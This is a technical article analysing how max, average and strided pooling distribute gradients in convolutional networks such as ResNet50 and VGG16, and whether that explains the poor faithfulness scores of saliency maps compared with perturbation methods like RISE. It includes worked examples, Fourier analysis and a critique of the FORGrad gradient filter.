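# Pooling and the Faithfulness of Gradient-Based Attributions in Convolutional Networks

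## How pooling layers pass gradients back to the image

A convolutional neural network is an artificial neural network used mainly to classify images. Most of its layers slide small filters over a grid of numbers to produce new grids, called feature maps. Pooling layers between some of these layers shrink the maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, and average pooling replaces each window with its mean. The last layer outputs a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

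An attribution map is an image-sized array that scores how much each pixel mattered to one of the network's outputs. Gradient-based methods compute the map from derivatives inside the network, while perturbation-based methods alter the image and measure how the output changes. Gradient-based methods are much faster. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) reports that on ResNet50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, the simplest gradient-based method took 0.78 seconds to explain 100 images and a perturbation-based method took 626 seconds. But gradient-based maps tend to look speckled, and they often predict poorly how removing pixels will change the output. Muzellec and colleagues attribute much of this to max pooling, which they found adds fine-grained noise to the gradient.

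That explanation combines separate claims, and some could be true without the others. Pooling could change the pattern of the gradient without making the map a worse guide to the network. It could also make the map worse but be a minor cause compared with others. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing exactly what a pooling layer does to a gradient.

### The class score and its derivative

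The simplest gradient-based attribution is saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced for networks of this kind. They start from a linear classifier, where the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ is a weighted sum of pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. There the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

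$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in $w$. A colour image has three entries per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value of the three. The resulting maps look rough, but they contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to produce bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where they got a 46.4% error rate with a network trained only on image labels. The winning entry had an error rate of 29.9%.

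To find $w$, the computer runs the network forward once and then works back from the score, layer by layer, in the backward pass. At each layer, it uses the derivative of the score with respect to the layer's outputs (the incoming gradient) to compute the derivative with respect to the layer's inputs. A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of nearby inputs, so the backward pass sends each output's gradient back to those inputs, multiplied by the same weights. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, passes the gradient on unchanged where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere.

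### Three ways of shrinking a map

For pooling, *Adaptive Signal Variances* (2020) puts the two common cases in one formula. If $g$ is the output of a window with $T$ values $x_1, \dots, x_T$, then

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ if } x_i \text{ is the largest value, } 0 \text{ otherwise} & \text{(max pooling)} \\ 1/T & \text{(average pooling)} \end{cases}$$

Max pooling therefore sends the whole incoming gradient to the position that held the maximum in the forward pass, and software can skip the other positions, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2018) describes. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among the positions in the window. Where windows overlap, one position can receive gradients from several of them, and these are added together, as *ONNXExplainer* (2023) explains for both kinds of pooling.

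A network can also shrink a map by skipping positions. The stride of a layer is the step between neighbouring windows, so a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 reads every other position in every other row. Its backward rule is the convolution rule with a single weight. Only the positions the layer reads get a gradient, which is the incoming gradient times that weight, and these positions are the same quarter of the map for every input. Max and average pooling with a 1×1 window and a stride of 2 are identical, because the maximum and the mean of one number are the same.

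The example below applies the three rules to one 4×4 feature map. The 2×2 windows do not overlap, each window receives an incoming gradient of 1, and the 1×1 layer has a weight of 1. The layer that skips positions keeps the top-left value of each window.

| Row | Feature map | Gradient, max pooling | Gradient, average pooling | Gradient, 1×1 with stride 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 1, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
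| 2 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 6, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

All three gradients add up to 4, so the layers preserve the total and differ only in how they distribute it. Max pooling and the 1×1 layer both leave twelve of the sixteen positions at zero. With max pooling, the four nonzero positions depend on the image and move when a different value becomes the largest in a window. With the 1×1 layer, they are the same for every image and form a regular grid of large and small values, the simplest form of what the literature calls a checkerboard pattern. The 6 in the bottom left corner, the largest number on the map, gets no gradient from the 1×1 layer because the layer does not use it.

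Average pooling leaves no pattern, but that doesn't make its gradient more informative, since the 5 and the 1 beside it both get ¼. *HOPE* (2023) describes average pooling as a convolution with fixed, equal weights, so its gradient is the same for any input. Max pooling's gradient at least marks which position produced the output.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency, the rate at which values rise and fall across a map, is the usual measure of how speckled the map is. A map that fades slowly from bright on the left to dark on the right has a low spatial frequency, while one that alternates between bright and dark at every pixel has the highest frequency a pixel grid can represent. The standard unit is cycles per image, where a cycle is one full change from bright to dark and back, so an image 224 pixels wide can have at most 112 cycles across its width.

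Any map is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a Fourier transform computes how strong each wave is. For example, the row 1, 0, 1, 0 is a constant ½ plus half of the wave +1, −1, +1, −1. In two dimensions, the 1×1 layer's gradient has a quarter of its power (the squared strength of the waves) in the constant part and three quarters in waves that flip sign at every step along the rows, the columns or both. The max-pooling gradient also has three quarters of its power outside the constant part, but scattered irregularly over slower and faster waves. The average-pooling gradient has only the constant part.

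Muzellec and colleagues apply the same tool to full-sized maps. They average the wave strengths over all directions at each frequency and over 1,000 images, then fit a straight line to the resulting curve. The closer the line's downward slope is to zero, the more high-frequency content the maps have. In a real network, the gradient continues from the pooling layer through the convolutions below, each of which spreads a nonzero entry over several positions. Finding out how much of the pattern reaches the image requires an experiment on a trained network.

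### A window with two nearly equal values

The frequency content of an attribution map describes how the map looks but doesn't show whether it is correct. A smaller example is enough to examine correctness. It has one pooling window with the values 1.00, 0.99, 0.20 and 0.10, and the pooled output serves as the class score.

If the three largest values in a max pooling window are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.20, the output is 1.00. The gradient is correctly 1 for the 1.00 and 0 for the other values, since lowering the 1.00 by 0.005 lowers the output by 0.005, and changing any other value by that much leaves the output unchanged. But setting the 1.00 to zero, which is roughly what removing a pixel does, lowers the output by only 0.01, because the 0.99 becomes the maximum. Setting both the 1.00 and the 0.99 to zero lowers the output to 0.20, a loss of 0.80. Estimating these losses from the gradient would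 give 1.00 for the first removal and no further loss for the second.

Although it can be a poor guide to larger changes, the gradient through max pooling is the exact local derivative, as it is for average pooling, strided layers and the network as a whole. The one exception is a tie for the maximum, where the derivative does not exist and the software has to pick a position. Ties hardly matter in a trained network, because networks of ReLUs and pooling layers are differentiable almost everywhere, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Windows full of zeros, which are also ties, are common after a ReLU, but the ReLU blocks any gradient the pooling layer sends to them.

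Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction between local attributions, which describe the effect of tiny changes around the actual input, and global ones, which describe what a feature contributes compared with its absence. Their example is an investor whose capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The derivatives show that the next dollar should go into $x_2$. However, if the investor holds $100,000 in $x_1$ and $1,000 in $x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes $105,000 to the final sum and $x_2$ only $10,000. Tests that remove pixels measure contributions of this kind, while saliency is based on the derivatives.

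In real networks, a derivative can hold over only a very short range. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved an image along a line so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivative for a single pixel swung sharply. They did not isolate the cause, which could be ReLUs as well as pooling, since ReLUs switch on and off under small changes just as the winning position in a pooling window does.

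### Methods that look further than the derivative

Several methods try to turn derivatives into contributions, and the window above is a convenient place to compare them. The simplest is gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For average pooling the estimate is exact. In a window with values 1, 0.99, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is 0.5725, and gradient times input gives 0.25, 0.2475, 0.05 and 0.025, which add up to 0.5725. Zeroing any group of values lowers the output by the sum of their scores. This holds only for the output of the pooling layer, since the network still has ReLUs before and after it. For max pooling, gradient times input is zero everywhere except at the maximum.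 Smilkov and colleagues mention that when the method is applied to pixels, a pixel with the value 0 always scores zero, so a black ball on a white background would stay unmarked if black is 0.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the actual image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

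Integrated gradients was designed to handle saturation. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is therefore zero, even though the output of 1 is due entirely to $x$. Averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input includes the nonzero gradients between 0 and 1. The method also guarantees completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

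Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness but still gives all the credit in the pooling window to one position. On the way from all zeros to (1.00, 0.99, 0.20, 0.10) the four values grow in proportion, so the same position is always the largest and receives the full 1.00. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the minimum of two inputs with values 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while a cost-sharing rule from economics, which averages over every order of adding the inputs, gives each input half. They call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. The cost-sharing rule would split the credit in the pooling window into about 0.46, 0.45, 0.06 and 0.03. Integrated Gradients has a reputation as the uniquely justified method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each uniqueness proof fixes the path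 and the class of permitted methods in advance.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, averages saliency maps $M_c$ over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

They found that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps and saw little change beyond 50 copies, judging by eye, since they had no quantitative test. The effect on max pooling is easy to work out if one adds the noise directly to the window. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the 1.00 stays ahead of the 0.99 in about 53% of the copies, so the average gradient is roughly 0.53 and 0.47. The averaging shares the gradient between near-equals and gives practically nothing to the 0.20 and the 0.10. (*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) gets a similar sharing by softening the max-pooling rule in the backward pass alone.)

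RISE uses no gradient. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by many random masks $M_i$, run the network on each masked copy, and score a pixel $\lambda$ by the average output over the copies that kept it:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

RISE draws each mask on a coarse grid and enlarges it smoothly, because masking single pixels independently would need far more samples and small pixel changes can distort a network's output. These smooth masks make RISE maps smooth regardless of the network.

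The table shows the result of applying each method to the max-pooling window. The occlusion row gives the drop in output when each value is zeroed on its own. The RISE masks keep each value with probability one half.

| Method | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
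| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.798 | 0.785 |

Only RISE puts all four values in order. Occlusion uses no derivative but, like saliency, gives the 0.99 a score of zero, so the maximum itself causes part of the problem. No set of four scores can match the effect of every removal, because the scores of the two leading values would have to be 0.01 and 0 to match the single removals and yet add up to 0.80 to match the joint one. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They say that a method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, its scores add up to the drop in output from removing that set. They show that none of the methods they study, including occlusion, can do this for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

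Removing pixels from a handwritten digit gave the same result in a small network with sigmoids. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the output fastest at first, because occlusion had found pixels that matter individually. After about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients lowered the output more, since that method had found pixels that matter together.

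### Insertion, deletion and the difference between them

The most common test of an attribution map is based on removing pixels, and its present form comes from Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed from the image in order of attributed importance, highest first. A good map makes the curve drop early, so a small area under it is better. The insertion curve starts from an image without usable detail and plots the same probability as the pixels are added in the same order, and a large area is better. The insertion-deletion score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

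The pooling window can again stand in for a whole network. Removed values become zero, and the area is the mean output over the four steps, as in Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. If a map ranks the values in the order 1.00, 0.99, 0.20, 0.10, deletion lowers the output to 0.99, 0.20, 0.10 and then 0, with a mean of 0.3225. Under insertion the output is 1.00 at every step, so the mean is also 1.00. The score is the insertion mean minus the deletion mean, or 0.6775.

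Saliency ranks the 1.00 first and leaves the other three tied at zero. If the software breaks the tie in the order 0.10, 0.20, 0.99, deletion gives 0.99 three times and then 0, a mean of 0.7425. Insertion still gives 1.00, so the score falls to 0.2575. With max pooling, the same saliency map can therefore score from about 0.26 to 0.68 depending on how the tie is broken, and the whole spread comes from deletion. In a real network, the convolutions and the overlap between many paths break such ties, but not necessarily well. The example shows one way max pooling can lower the score, but not how much this effect contributes to the low scores of real saliency maps.

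Scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can infer the content of small blurred patches from their surroundings. For insertion they start with a heavily blurred image, because sharp-edged regions on a plain canvas can look like objects; an oval patch, for example, may resemble a balloon. Møller and colleagues tested three methods with different fillings on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. RISE scored 0.267 with zeros and 0.198 with blur, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.191 and 0.160. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but scores from papers that fill pixels differently are not comparable.

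According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones because it starts far from the original image and gains from adding secondary details early. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does well on insertion. It prefers deletion as a test because the images produced by the first deletions are still close to the original. This complicates the argument about pooling, since a method that smooths a map may score better on insertion partly because the map is smooth.

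### Other meanings of faithfulness

Many papers call the insertion-deletion score "faithfulness", but the word generally means how well an attribution map matches what the network responds to, and there are other ways to measure that.

μFidelity, which Muzellec and colleagues also report, removes random sets of pixels and computes the correlation between the drop in the score and the attributed importance of each set. It uses the size of the attributions and not only their order. It seems to have the opposite bias from insertion: Muzellec and colleagues found that even random maps do better on it when they contain more high-frequency content. A map can therefore improve on one measure and stand still on the other, and a claim that pooling lowers faithfulness needs to name the measure.

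Both measures feed the network images unlike those it was trained on, so a score may drop only because the altered image is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 as a reason to rely on axioms such as completeness. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoid it by building a 17-layer network by hand. The network identifies the most common colour among the patches in an image by counting pixels, so they know which pixels count and that each counts equally, and they can compare an attribution map with the truth directly. They set the weights themselves because training on artificial images is not enough. One network they trained reached 100% accuracy while ignoring half of the objects they had meant it to use. They then added channels that respond erratically to any colour outside the designed set, to imitate a trained network on unfamiliar input, and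 found that the usual removal tests became unreliable. However, a hand-built colour counter is very different from ResNet50, and nobody has the true map for a trained network, so the experiments on pooling rely on removal tests.

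## Replacing max pooling with average pooling in ResNet50 and VGG16

To find out how much of the pooling pattern remains in real networks, Muzellec and colleagues examined, layer by layer, the gradients of VGG16 and ResNet50V2, a revised version of ResNet50. They compared each network with a copy that used average pooling instead of max pooling, and found less high-frequency content in the copy's gradients. This comparison is the main evidence that max pooling makes gradients noisy. However, it measured only the pattern of the gradients, not the faithfulness of attribution maps. Also, most of the layers labeled as max pooling in ResNet50V2 do not take a maximum.

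### Checkerboards in earlier work

The pattern was already familiar from work on networks that generate images, which often leave a faint checkerboard on their pictures. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the checkerboard to deconvolution, a type of layer that builds a large map from a small one by spreading each value of the small map over a square of the large one. If the squares are three positions wide and start every two positions, they overlap unevenly. Along a row, positions alternate between receiving one contribution and two. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some positions receive four times as many contributions as others.

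The backward pass of a convolution is a deconvolution, so a convolution with a stride of 2 can leave the same grid in a gradient. A window whose width is a multiple of the stride avoids the uneven overlap, but Odena and colleagues found that networks with such windows often learn weights that produce a similar pattern.

They saw the effect in DeepDream, a program that repeatedly changes an image in the direction of a gradient to strengthen a network's response. Severe artifacts built up when the program always presented the image in the same position, and shifting it a little at every step reduced them. They also saw it in generative adversarial networks, where a generator learns to make images from the gradient of a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generated images had strong artifacts that repeated every two pixels when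 the discriminator's first layer was a convolution with a stride of 2, but only very mild artifacts when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

Besides grids, DeepDream's artifacts included a less organised high-frequency pattern, which Odena and colleagues believed max pooling had caused. They did not test this, but it fits the 4×4 example above, where max pooling scattered the gradient irregularly and the layer that skips positions produced a grid.

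A year later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran into the same problem in *Feature Visualization* (2017). When they optimised images to activate particular neurons without further constraints, the images filled with high-frequency noise. They reported that every strided convolution or pooling layer creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient magnitudes. They thought this was an important part of the explanation, though they did not fully understand why the noise forms. The noisy images did activate the neurons strongly, so the high frequencies in the gradient reflected something the network responds to.

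### The Fourier signature and its slope

A checkerboard can be seen by looking at the gradients, but this isn't enough to compare dozens of layers. To compare them, Muzellec and colleagues use the averaged frequency curve described earlier, which they call the Fourier signature, and the slope of its best-fitting straight line, which they call the power/frequency slope.

A slope nearer zero means more high-frequency content. In pure random noise, for example, waves of all frequencies are about equally strong, so the line is almost flat. The paper sometimes describes gradient-based methods as having a lower slope than perturbation-based ones, but by its own definition their slope is higher because it is less negative.

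A short row of numbers shows why a layer that skips positions flattens the signature. Suppose the gradient arriving at the layer is 4, 3, 2, 1, which is smooth. Going backwards, a layer with a 1×1 window, a weight of 1 and a stride of 2 puts a zero after each value:

$$4,\ 0,\ 3,\ 0,\ 2,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0$$

Inserting zeros in this way copies the slow waves of the short row to the high-frequency end of the long row, at full strength. However smooth the incoming gradient is, the outgoing gradient has fast waves as strong as its slow ones. Average pooling over pairs gives a different row:

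$$2,\ 2,\ 1.5,\ 1.5,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ 0.5$$

The highest-frequency wave, which flips sign at every position, has disappeared. But the row now goes down in steps, and a step contains some fairly high frequencies. The average-pooling gradient in the 4×4 example had no steps only because every window received the same incoming gradient. In a real network the incoming gradient varies, so average pooling reduces the high-frequency content but doesn't eliminate it.

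One weakness of the slope is that it depends on the size of the map. A map 14 positions wide can hold at most 7 cycles, and a map 28 positions wide can hold 14. If the signature falls by the same amount over twice as many cycles, the slope is half as steep, even though the map is no noisier relative to its size. The slope also depends on the overall size of the gradient if the line is fitted to the raw wave strengths, as the definition reads, because doubling every value in the gradient then doubles the slope. Slopes are safest to compare between maps of the same size.

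### Trained, untrained and average-pooling networks

Muzellec and colleagues used this measure to compute the slope of the gradient at each layer of ResNet50V2. In the trained network, the slope jumped at each max-pooling layer between blocks, and the gradients just behind these layers showed a clear checkerboard pattern. In their conference talk, they added that the effect accumulates over the depth of the network.

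They then repeated the measurement on a ResNet50 with random weights and found a similar trend. The pattern therefore comes from the architecture, and training does not remove it. Odena and colleagues had seen the same in image generators, which produced checkerboard patterns before any training.

The third curve, from the network with average pooling, diverged clearly from the max-pooling curve and had less high-frequency content. VGG16 gave similar results. Muzellec and colleagues also repeated the comparisons with two other measures of fine detail, one based on how well a map compresses and the other on the Laplace operator, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring positions. The trends were the same, so they do not depend on using the slope as the measure.

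The comparison between max and average pooling connects the kind of pooling with the noise, because the maps in the two networks are the same size at any given layer. The jumps are weaker evidence of this connection, because the map also doubles in width at every jump, and that alone can move the slope towards zero.

Even with average pooling, some high-frequency content remained. The steps described above could account for part of it, and overlapping windows for another part. The first pooling layer of ResNet50V2 has 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, so an average-pooling layer of the same shape would also add a grid pattern to the gradient. If every window received an incoming gradient of 1, some positions would get 1/9, others 2/9 and others 4/9, and about 19% of the resulting gradient's power would lie outside its constant component. ReLUs could also contribute. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness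 Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) traces noisy gradients to the sharp transitions in ReLUs.

Muzellec and colleagues identify both max pooling and striding as sources of the noise. The calculation in the table shows how the two can combine, assuming 2×2 windows, independent random values in the feature map, and an incoming gradient of 1 for every window. The table gives the share of positions that receive any gradient and the share of the gradient's power outside the constant part.

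| Stride of the max-pooling layer | Positions with a gradient | Power outside the constant part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 66% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% |

With a stride of 1, max pooling does not shrink the map, but two thirds of the gradient's power is already outside the constant part, because a large value can be the maximum in several windows, leaving its neighbours with no gradient. Average pooling with the same stride would leave no pattern. Taking a maximum is therefore enough to roughen a gradient, and a larger stride makes it rougher. At a stride of 4, the windows do not touch and cover only a quarter of the map. Neighbouring values in a real feature map are similar, so the exact shares will differ. Comparing strides in a real network would also be harder, because changing the stride alters the size of every later map, and the slope depends on that size.

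### Max pooling with a 1×1 window

The standard ResNet50 has only one max-pooling layer, close to the input, so the mention of max pooling between its blocks is odd. The source code of Keras, a deep-learning library, probably explains it. The Keras ResNet50V2 has a "MaxPooling2D" layer with a 1×1 window and a stride of 2 in each of the three blocks that shrink the feature map. Later Keras code has the same layers.

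These three layers therefore take no maximum and only skip positions, exactly like the 1×1 layer in the 4×4 example. The network halves the width of its maps five times, and only one of the five steps involves a real maximum:

| Width of the map | What shrinks it | Takes a maximum? |
|---|---|---|
| 224 to 112 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | No |
| 112 to 56 | 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | Yes |
| 56 to 28 | 3×3 convolution, stride 2, with 1×1 "max pooling", stride 2, in parallel | No |
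| 28 to 14 | the same pair | No |
| 14 to 7 | the same pair | No |

Muzellec and colleagues very likely used this version. They call their network ResNet50V2 and describe max-pooling layers between its blocks, where Keras also has them. Xplique, an attribution library that includes their gradient filter, works with TensorFlow, the software that Keras networks traditionally run on. They also saw a clear checkerboard in the gradients behind the layers between the blocks. Skipping positions produces this pattern, while taking a real maximum produces an irregular scatter.

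The layers come in pairs because each ResNet block adds the output of a few convolutions to a copy of its input, which travels along a shortcut. A block that shrinks the map has to shrink both. In Keras's ResNet50V2, the 1×1 layer does this on the shortcut, and a 3×3 convolution with a stride of 2 does it on the main path. The gradient at the block's input is the sum of the gradients from the two paths. The shortcut returns a gradient to one position in four. The convolution has the uneven overlap that Odena and colleagues described, so it reads some positions once, some twice and some four times. The shortcut's positions are the ones the convolution reads only once, so the two patterns partly offset each other. Both still repeat every two positions, and how far they cancel depends on the weights.

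Max and average pooling are identical with a 1×1 window, so swapping one for the other in the shortcuts of ResNet50V2 would have had no effect. To make a difference, the new layers must have averaged over larger windows, in which case the experiment compared averaging with skipping positions. The swap also replaced the network's strided convolutions. The drop in high-frequency content could come from replacing these convolutions, the pooling in the shortcuts, or the one max-pooling layer near the input whose window is larger than 1×1, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

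VGG16 is the cleaner test because all of its convolutions have a stride of 1, and only its max-pooling layers, which have 2×2 windows and a stride of 2, shrink the feature maps. Replacing these layers with average pooling changes only how each window's output is computed. The high-frequency content of the gradient dropped in VGG16 as well, so taking a maximum does add high frequencies to the gradient of a real network.

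What the two networks have in common is that the gradient of a window goes to a single position. In VGG16 the image decides which one it is, and on the shortcuts of ResNet50V2 it is always the same corner. "Max pooling" is too narrow a name for the cause in ResNet50V2, and someone who removed only the real max-pooling layer from that network should expect most of the checkerboard to remain. (Researchers have also tried to repair strided convolutions directly.)

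The stride-1 convolutions between the pooling layers weaken the pattern somewhat on its way to the image. For example, a convolution three positions wide with equal weights turns the row 1, 0, 1, 0 into ⅓, ⅔, ⅓, ⅔, which reduces the alternating wave to a third of its strength. But trained filters do not have equal weights, and a filter that detects edges has weights of opposite sign side by side, which can strengthen fast waves.

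### The Taylor-expansion test

The evidence so far doesn't show whether the high frequencies are useless. Muzellec and colleagues call them noise, and support this by testing how well a gradient predicts the network's output. For a small change $\varepsilon$ to the image, they estimate the new output as the old output plus $\varepsilon \cdot \nabla_x f(x)$. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, the linear approximation that saliency also uses.

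They removed all waves above a cut-off frequency $\sigma$ from the gradient, wrote the result as $\nabla_\sigma f(x)$, and measured the error of the estimate:

$$\zeta(x,\sigma) = \big\lVert f(x+\varepsilon) - \big(f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla_\sigma f(x)\big)\big\rVert_2$$

Dividing this by the error with the unfiltered gradient gives a ratio, which is 1 when the filtered gradient predicts the output as well as the full one. The cut-offs ran from 224, which removes nothing, down to 5. At a cut-off of 5, the paper's square filter keeps 121 of the 50,176 components of a 224×224 map, or about 0.2%.

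They used three controls: replacing the gradient with zeros, so that the estimate was the old output; shuffling the gradient's values among the pixels; and drawing random values between the gradient's smallest and largest value. On ResNet50V2, the error with the filtered gradients stayed very close to the error with the full gradient and below that of all three controls. A vision transformer, which is not built from convolutions, gave similar results. On ConvNeXt, the advantage over zeros and shuffled values was less clear at some settings. They concluded that the high frequencies carry mostly non-essential information.

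How much this implies depends on the changes $\varepsilon$. A tiny network whose output is the sum of the first and third of four pixels has the gradient 1, 0, 1, 0. Removing the fast wave changes the gradient to ½, ½, ½, ½. The table compares the two estimates for different changes.

| Change to the image | True change in output | Estimate, full gradient | Estimate, filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
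| Raise all four pixels by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Raise only the first by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Raise only the second by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

When the pixels change together, the filtered gradient is as good as the full one, even though it no longer shows that the network ignores half of the pixels. In general, a change that contains only low frequencies gives no information about the high frequencies in a gradient, because their product sums to zero over the image.

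A second reason for caution is that the full gradient is the exact local derivative, so its error is practically zero for a small enough change. If the filter removes anything that matters to that change, the ratio must then become very large. A ratio near 1 means that the changes contained few high frequencies, or that they were so large that both estimates failed for another reason, such as ReLUs switching on and off or a different input becoming the maximum in a pooling window. The second case would still be useful to know about, since tests that remove pixels also make large changes. It would show that the gradient's high frequencies add little to a prediction over changes of that size, though not that they are errors.

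The controls do little to change this. A shuffled or random gradient predicts a change unrelated to the real one, so it can easily do worse than the zero gradient, which predicts no change. The zero gradient is the fairest of the three controls, and beating it shows that the slow waves carry information about the output, but not that the fast waves carry none.

The checkerboard pattern is noise in the sense that it appears in networks with random weights, so it reveals little about what a trained network has learned about, for instance, dogs. But it is also a true description of the network. Odena and colleagues wrote that the network will "care much more about some pixels" than others without good reason. If a classifier reacts more strongly to every second pixel, a map with a checkerboard is correct about small changes to single pixels, even if a person would prefer a smooth map.

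### From the pattern to faithfulness

Muzellec and colleagues show that ResNet50 and VGG16 have smoother gradients with average pooling, but they do not show that the resulting saliency maps better match the effects of removing pixels. They report no insertion-deletion or μFidelity scores for the networks with average pooling. In the talk, they nevertheless attribute the lower scores of gradient-based methods to the artifacts of max pooling and striding.

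A meaningful score would have been hard to get from these networks, because there is no report that anyone retrained them. Average pooling changes the forward pass as well as the backward pass. In the earlier window with two nearly equal values, the output falls from 1.00 to 0.5725. The later layers were trained on maxima, and VGG16 has five successive pooling layers that compound the difference. The modified network therefore computes a different function and could classify poorly. Muzellec and colleagues leave the effect of such replacements on accuracy to future work.

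The missing retraining is a smaller problem for the claim about patterns. Networks with random weights show much the same trend as trained ones, so retraining is unlikely to bring the high frequencies back to their old level. It matters a great deal for faithfulness, because if the probability of the predicted class is already low on the intact image, the insertion and deletion curves have little room to separate and every attribution method scores low.

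A fair test would require training two networks from scratch to similar accuracy, one with max pooling and one with average pooling, and then comparing saliency with a perturbation-based method such as RISE within each network. The comparison with RISE is necessary because two classifiers can differ in how well they classify images with missing pixels, which shifts the scores of all methods together. If max pooling is what lowers saliency's scores, the gap between saliency and RISE should be smaller in the network with average pooling. The experiment on ResNet50V2 and VGG16 is consistent with this prediction but did not test it.

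At this stage, the paper links high frequencies to faithfulness only through a correlation across methods. Gradient-based maps contain more high frequencies than perturbation-based ones and tend to score lower. On ResNet50V2, saliency has an insertion-deletion score of 0.18 and RISE has 0.41. But occlusion scores only 0.17, even though it gives all pixels in a patch the same value and so cannot produce pixel-sized speckle. Its weakness is instead that it misses patches that matter only in combination. The methods differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of high frequencies.

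The swap gives even less support to the claim that max pooling is the main cause. Muzellec and colleagues call it the primary source of the high-frequency noise, but they replaced only the layers that shrink the maps. They did not replace the ReLUs, for instance, and measure how much the slope changed, so the experiment cannot rank the causes. It also doesn't show how much of saliency's low score would remain if the gradient were perfectly smooth. One could estimate that by filtering the gradient of the unchanged network and scoring the map before and after.

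## Filtering high frequencies out of the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues used their pooling experiments to develop a fix, FORGrad, which removes high-frequency content from the gradient without changing the network. This makes it possible to compare one network's gradients on the same images with and without high frequencies, which swapping the pooling layers did not allow. On ResNet50, the filter raised saliency's insertion-deletion score by more than half. It is harder to tell whether the maps also became better explanations, because Muzellec and colleagues tuned the filter to maximise this score, and smooth maps may score higher whatever the network does.

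### How the filter works

For each image, FORGrad computes the gradient with an ordinary backward pass and applies a Fourier transform to it. It then sets every wave above a cut-off frequency $\sigma$ to zero and applies the inverse transform to the rest:

$$\nabla_\sigma f(x) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(m_\sigma \odot \mathcal{F}(\nabla_x f(x))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $m_\sigma$ is a mask that is 1 for the frequencies to keep and 0 for the rest. The attribution method filters every gradient it uses, so SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, for example, average many filtered gradients.

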